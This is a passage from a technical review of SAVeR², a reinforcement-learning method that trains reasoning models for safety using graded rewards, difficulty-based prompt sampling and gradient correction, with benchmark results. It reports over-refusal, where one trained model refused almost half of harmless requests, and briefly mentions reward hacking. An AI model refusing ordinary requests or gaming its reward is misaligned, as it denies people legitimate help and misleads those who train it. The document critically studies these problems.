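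SAVeR² starts with the short SFT warm-up described earlier and then trains the model with RL. Many RL methods give each response a single safety score. *SAVeR²* argues that one score can't represent both the trace and the answer, and encourages reward hacking. The method instead uses GPT-4o to grade four things, each from 0 to 1. The table follows the published grading instructions, except for usefulness, where it follows the paper's description.

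| Reward | Text graded | How a response earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reasoning, $R_{sr}$ | Trace | 0.5 for naming all the main risks, 0.5 for containing nothing harmful |
| Non-maliciousness, $R_{nm}$ | Answer | 0.5 for a safe answer, another 0.5 if it is also useful |
| Consistency, $R_c$ | Both | 0.4 if the answer follows from the trace, 0.3 if it adds no new information, 0.3 if both make the same decision |
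| Usefulness, $R_u$ | Answer | Constructive and safe advice alongside the refusal |

The total reward is

$$R_o=R_{sr}+\alpha_1R_{nm}+\alpha_2R_c+\alpha_3R_u$$

and all three weights are 1 by default. Before training, a different model writes guidelines for each prompt, listing the risks a good trace should mention, the harmful content to look for and the safe advice that would help.

Suppose the prompt is the earlier one about secretly killing a neighbour's dog, and the guidelines list cruelty, illegality and danger to other animals. A model writes that the plan is cruel and illegal, declines, and suggests mediation. It doesn't mention the danger to other animals, so it gets 0.5 for safety reasoning. If it gets full marks for the rest, the total is 3.5 out of 4. A single safe-or-unsafe score would have given this response full marks, so training on that score would not push the model to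 improve it.

Although the rewards have equal weights, usefulness accounts for 1.5 of the 4 available points, because it has its own reward and also determines half of the non-maliciousness reward.

### Choosing prompts by difficulty

A model learns little under GRPO from prompts it always handles well, so the SAVeR² researchers measure difficulty before RL. The warmed-up model answers each prompt several times, and the difficulty is $d=1-\bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward. This requires $\bar R$ to be between 0 and 1, so the researchers presumably divide the sum of the four rewards by 4. They also measure difficulty this way for a separate pool of mathematics, coding and general problems, which have their own rewards for correct answers.

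They discard the easiest tenth of each pool and sample from the rest with weights proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d-d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Here $d^*$ is the target difficulty and $s$ controls how closely the sample matches it. By default, they are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a prompt of difficulty 0.9 has a weight of $e^{-2}\approx0.14$, about a seventh that of a prompt at the target.

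This adapts the data to each model without anyone sorting prompts by hand. In the paper's comparison, the reward settled at a stable level with selected prompts but not with random ones. The mean is only a convenient target, though. If most prompts in a pool are easy, the mean also falls at an easy level, and the formula will favour prompts from which the model learns little.

### Correcting the safety gradient

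The most original part of SAVeR² deals with the safety tax. Each update uses two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters $\theta$ the opposite way. With learning rate $\eta$ and a weight $\beta$ on reasoning, the uncorrected update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,(g_s+\beta g_r)$$

The paper defines the tax of one update as the reasoning performance $J$ that the model would have had after the reasoning part alone, minus what it has after the full update. A first-order approximation, which treats $J$ as a straight slope near $\theta$, gives

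$$J(\theta-\eta\beta g_r)-J(\theta_{\text{new}})=-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle+O(\eta^2)$$

The inner product $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$ multiplies the matching coordinates of the two gradients and adds the results. When it is negative, the gradients conflict and the safety part of the update damages reasoning.

SAVeR² looks for the corrected gradient $\tilde g_s$ that is closest to $g_s$ but doesn't conflict with $g_r$:

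$$\min_{\tilde g_s}\ \tfrac12\|\tilde g_s-g_s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\tilde g_s,g_r\rangle\ge0$$

If the original gradients don't conflict, the answer is $g_s$ itself. If they do, the solution has the form $\tilde g_s=g_s+\lambda g_r$, because adding a multiple of $g_r$ is the shortest way to remove the conflict. The smallest sufficient correction makes the inner product exactly zero:

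$$\langle g_s,g_r\rangle+\lambda\|g_r\|^2=0,\quad\text{so}\quad\lambda=-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}$$

Without a conflict, this $\lambda$ is zero or negative, so a single formula covers both cases:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s+\max(0,\lambda)\,g_r$$

A model with only two parameters might have a reasoning gradient of $(0,1)$ and a safety gradient of $(2,-1)$. Their inner product is $2\times0+(-1)\times1=-1$, so they conflict. The squared length of the reasoning gradient is 1, so the corrected safety gradient is $(2,-1)+(0,1)=(2,0)$. The safety update changes the first parameter as much as before but no longer makes the change to the second that would have harmed reasoning.

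The correction can remove most of the safety gradient. If that gradient were $(1,-3)$, the corrected one would be $(1,0)$, with a tenth of the original squared length. To limit such losses, SAVeR² draws a set of candidate reasoning problems at each update and keeps those whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety gradient, but the reasoning gradient that the correction protects then leaves out the problems that the safety update threatens most.

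### Why the protection is only first-order

The correction guarantees that a very small step in the safety direction won't harm reasoning. Actual training steps may not be that small, and the reasoning loss can curve upwards along the way. Suppose the reasoning loss is $b+5a^2$, where the parameters $a$ and $b$ both start at zero. Its gradient there is $(0,1)$, as in the example. With $\beta=1$, the corrected update moves the parameters by $-\eta(2,1)$.

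At a learning rate of 0.1, $a$ becomes −0.2 and $b$ becomes −0.1. The loss rises from 0 to $-0.1+0.2=0.1$, so reasoning gets worse even though the gradients didn't conflict. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls to $-0.01+0.002=-0.008$, so reasoning improves.

*SAVeR²* proves a limit on the total damage over $T$ updates:

$$\text{safety tax}\le\frac L2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t^2\,\|\tilde g_{s,t}+\beta g_{r,t}\|^2$$

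The constant $L$ describes how sharply the reasoning loss can curve. The limit shrinks quickly with the learning rate, but the paper gives no value for $L$, so nobody can calculate the limit for an actual model. This result is weaker than the abstract's claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax.

The practical method also departs from the proof. The reasoning gradient comes from a small batch of problems, which may not represent all the abilities worth protecting. Common optimisers such as AdamW, which the researchers used for the warm-up, rescale each parameter's step separately, and this can bring back a conflict that the correction removed. The paper's text and pseudocode give different updates. The text adds the reasoning gradient to the corrected safety gradient, but the pseudocode applies only the safety gradient.

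### Results from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters

The researchers used SAVeR² to train three of DeepSeek's student models and the full R1, which needed 1,024 processors. The table gives percentages before and after this training. BSA measures whether the model identifies the risks in a request within the trace itself. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, except for R1, where it is the MMLU score.

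| Model | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe traces on BSA | General ability | General ability after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 56.0 → 98.0 | 11.0 → 30.6 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 43.5 |
| 7B student | 53.2 → 98.4 | 24.6 → 77.9 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 61.5 |
| 14B student | 56.0 → 100.0 | 38.4 → 76.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 68.7 |
| R1, 671B | – | 38.0 → 73.0 | 86.6 → 85.3 | – |

The students became very safe and kept nearly all of their average ability, while STAR-1 lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The large gains on BSA are less surprising, because the training explicitly rewards traces for naming risks. On this test, the smallest student scored 30.6% with SAVeR², barely above its 29.3% with STAR-1.

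Performance still dropped on some individual tests. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 10 fewer of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems than before training. MMLU scores fell on three of the four models, by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

Over-refusal is a bigger problem. The researchers added harmless prompts from a dataset called FalseReject and rewarded the model for recognising them as harmless and answering well. They compared the 7-billion-parameter student with and without these prompts. Over-refusal is averaged over three sets of harmless prompts, and safety over StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, both in per cent.

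| Training of the 7B student | Over-refusal | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3 | 96.0 |

The paper's main results for this student show very high safety scores, which match those of the version trained without harmless prompts. That version refused almost half of the harmless requests, more than most developers would accept. The version trained with harmless prompts refused far fewer and was still safer than STAR-1, but it refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as the untrained model. The paper reports no over-refusal test for R1.

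The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The BSA column here combines the scores for the trace and the answer.

| Version of the 7B student | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | BSA | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| No safety-reasoning reward | 93.7 | 89.6 | 52.1 | 92.2 | 34.9 |
| No non-maliciousness reward | 78.2 | 66.4 | 46.1 | 90.6 | 34.3 |
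| No consistency reward | 92.8 | 93.2 | 47.9 | 91.8 | 30.1 |
| No reasoning problems | 98.3 | 99.2 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| No gradient protection | 98.9 | 97.2 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |

The rewards clearly matter for safety, especially the one for non-maliciousness. The evidence for the gradient correction is much weaker. Without it, the model solved about 12 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems and two fewer on LiveCodeBench. Removing the safety-reasoning reward raised the LiveCodeBench score by the same amount, although that reward has no obvious connection with coding. The BSA score also fell by 9 points without the correction, even though the correction can only shorten the safety gradient. Repeated runs would show how much of these differences is due to chance.

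### What people still have to choose

SAVeR² calculates the gradient correction and the difficulty of each prompt, but people still choose most of the related settings by hand. A validation set, a group of test prompts set aside for this purpose, can help with some of these choices.

| Choice in SAVeR² | Value | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, KL weight and number of updates | See the first table | Validation set |
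| Cut-off for easy prompts and target difficulty | Easiest tenth; mean of the rest | Validation set |
| Number of reasoning problems to draw and keep | Set by the developer | Validation set |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Comparison with human labels |
| Guidelines and points for each reward | Written by a model; fixed by the researchers | Partly a value judgment |
| Weights of the rewards | All 1 | Partly a value judgment |
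| Acceptable over-refusal | 22.3% in the version with harmless prompts | Value judgment |

The researchers checked several of these settings. GPT-4o's grades agreed with human grades in 90% to 94% of cases, and the guidelines cut its average error from 0.16 to 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. Replacing GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B lowered the trained model's average safety only from 98.7% to 97.5%. The paper doesn't report how the weaker judge affected over-refusal, where its mistakes could matter more.

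They also tried unequal reward weights, which made training less stable and the models less safe. But they compared the weights on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, the same tests used for the main results, and again left out over-refusal. A developer who cares more about useful answers might prefer different weights even if the model became slightly less safe.

A validation set can measure how much over-refusal each setting causes, as the TARS experiments did for the share of harmful prompts, but deciding how much is acceptable takes judgment. Jin and colleagues call the boundary between safety and helpfulness "inherently subjective" and expect different applications to need different balances. Zhang and colleagues made such a judgment when they accepted 12% over-refusal.

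Combining the measures into one score still requires a judgment about how much each one matters. *SAVeR²* ranks methods by the harmonic mean of safety and the share of harmless prompts answered, which puts STAR-1 ahead of SafeChain, 76.9 to 73.9. If the developer instead uses a weighted average, with weight $w$ on safety, STAR-1 scores $94.3w+65.0(1-w)$ and SafeChain scores $59.3w+98.0(1-w)$. STAR-1 then ranks higher if $w$ is above about 0.49, and SafeChain ranks higher if it is below.

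The gradient correction also reflects a value judgment, because it allows no first-order loss of reasoning, however much safety the model would gain in return. Shortening the safety gradient from $(1,-3)$ to $(1,0)$ protects reasoning but loses most of that step's progress on safety. The same mathematics could protect safety from the reasoning gradient instead. The developer of a chatbot that advises patients about medicines might gladly accept a slightly lower score in competition mathematics for fewer dangerous answers, but SAVeR² is designed to avoid that trade.
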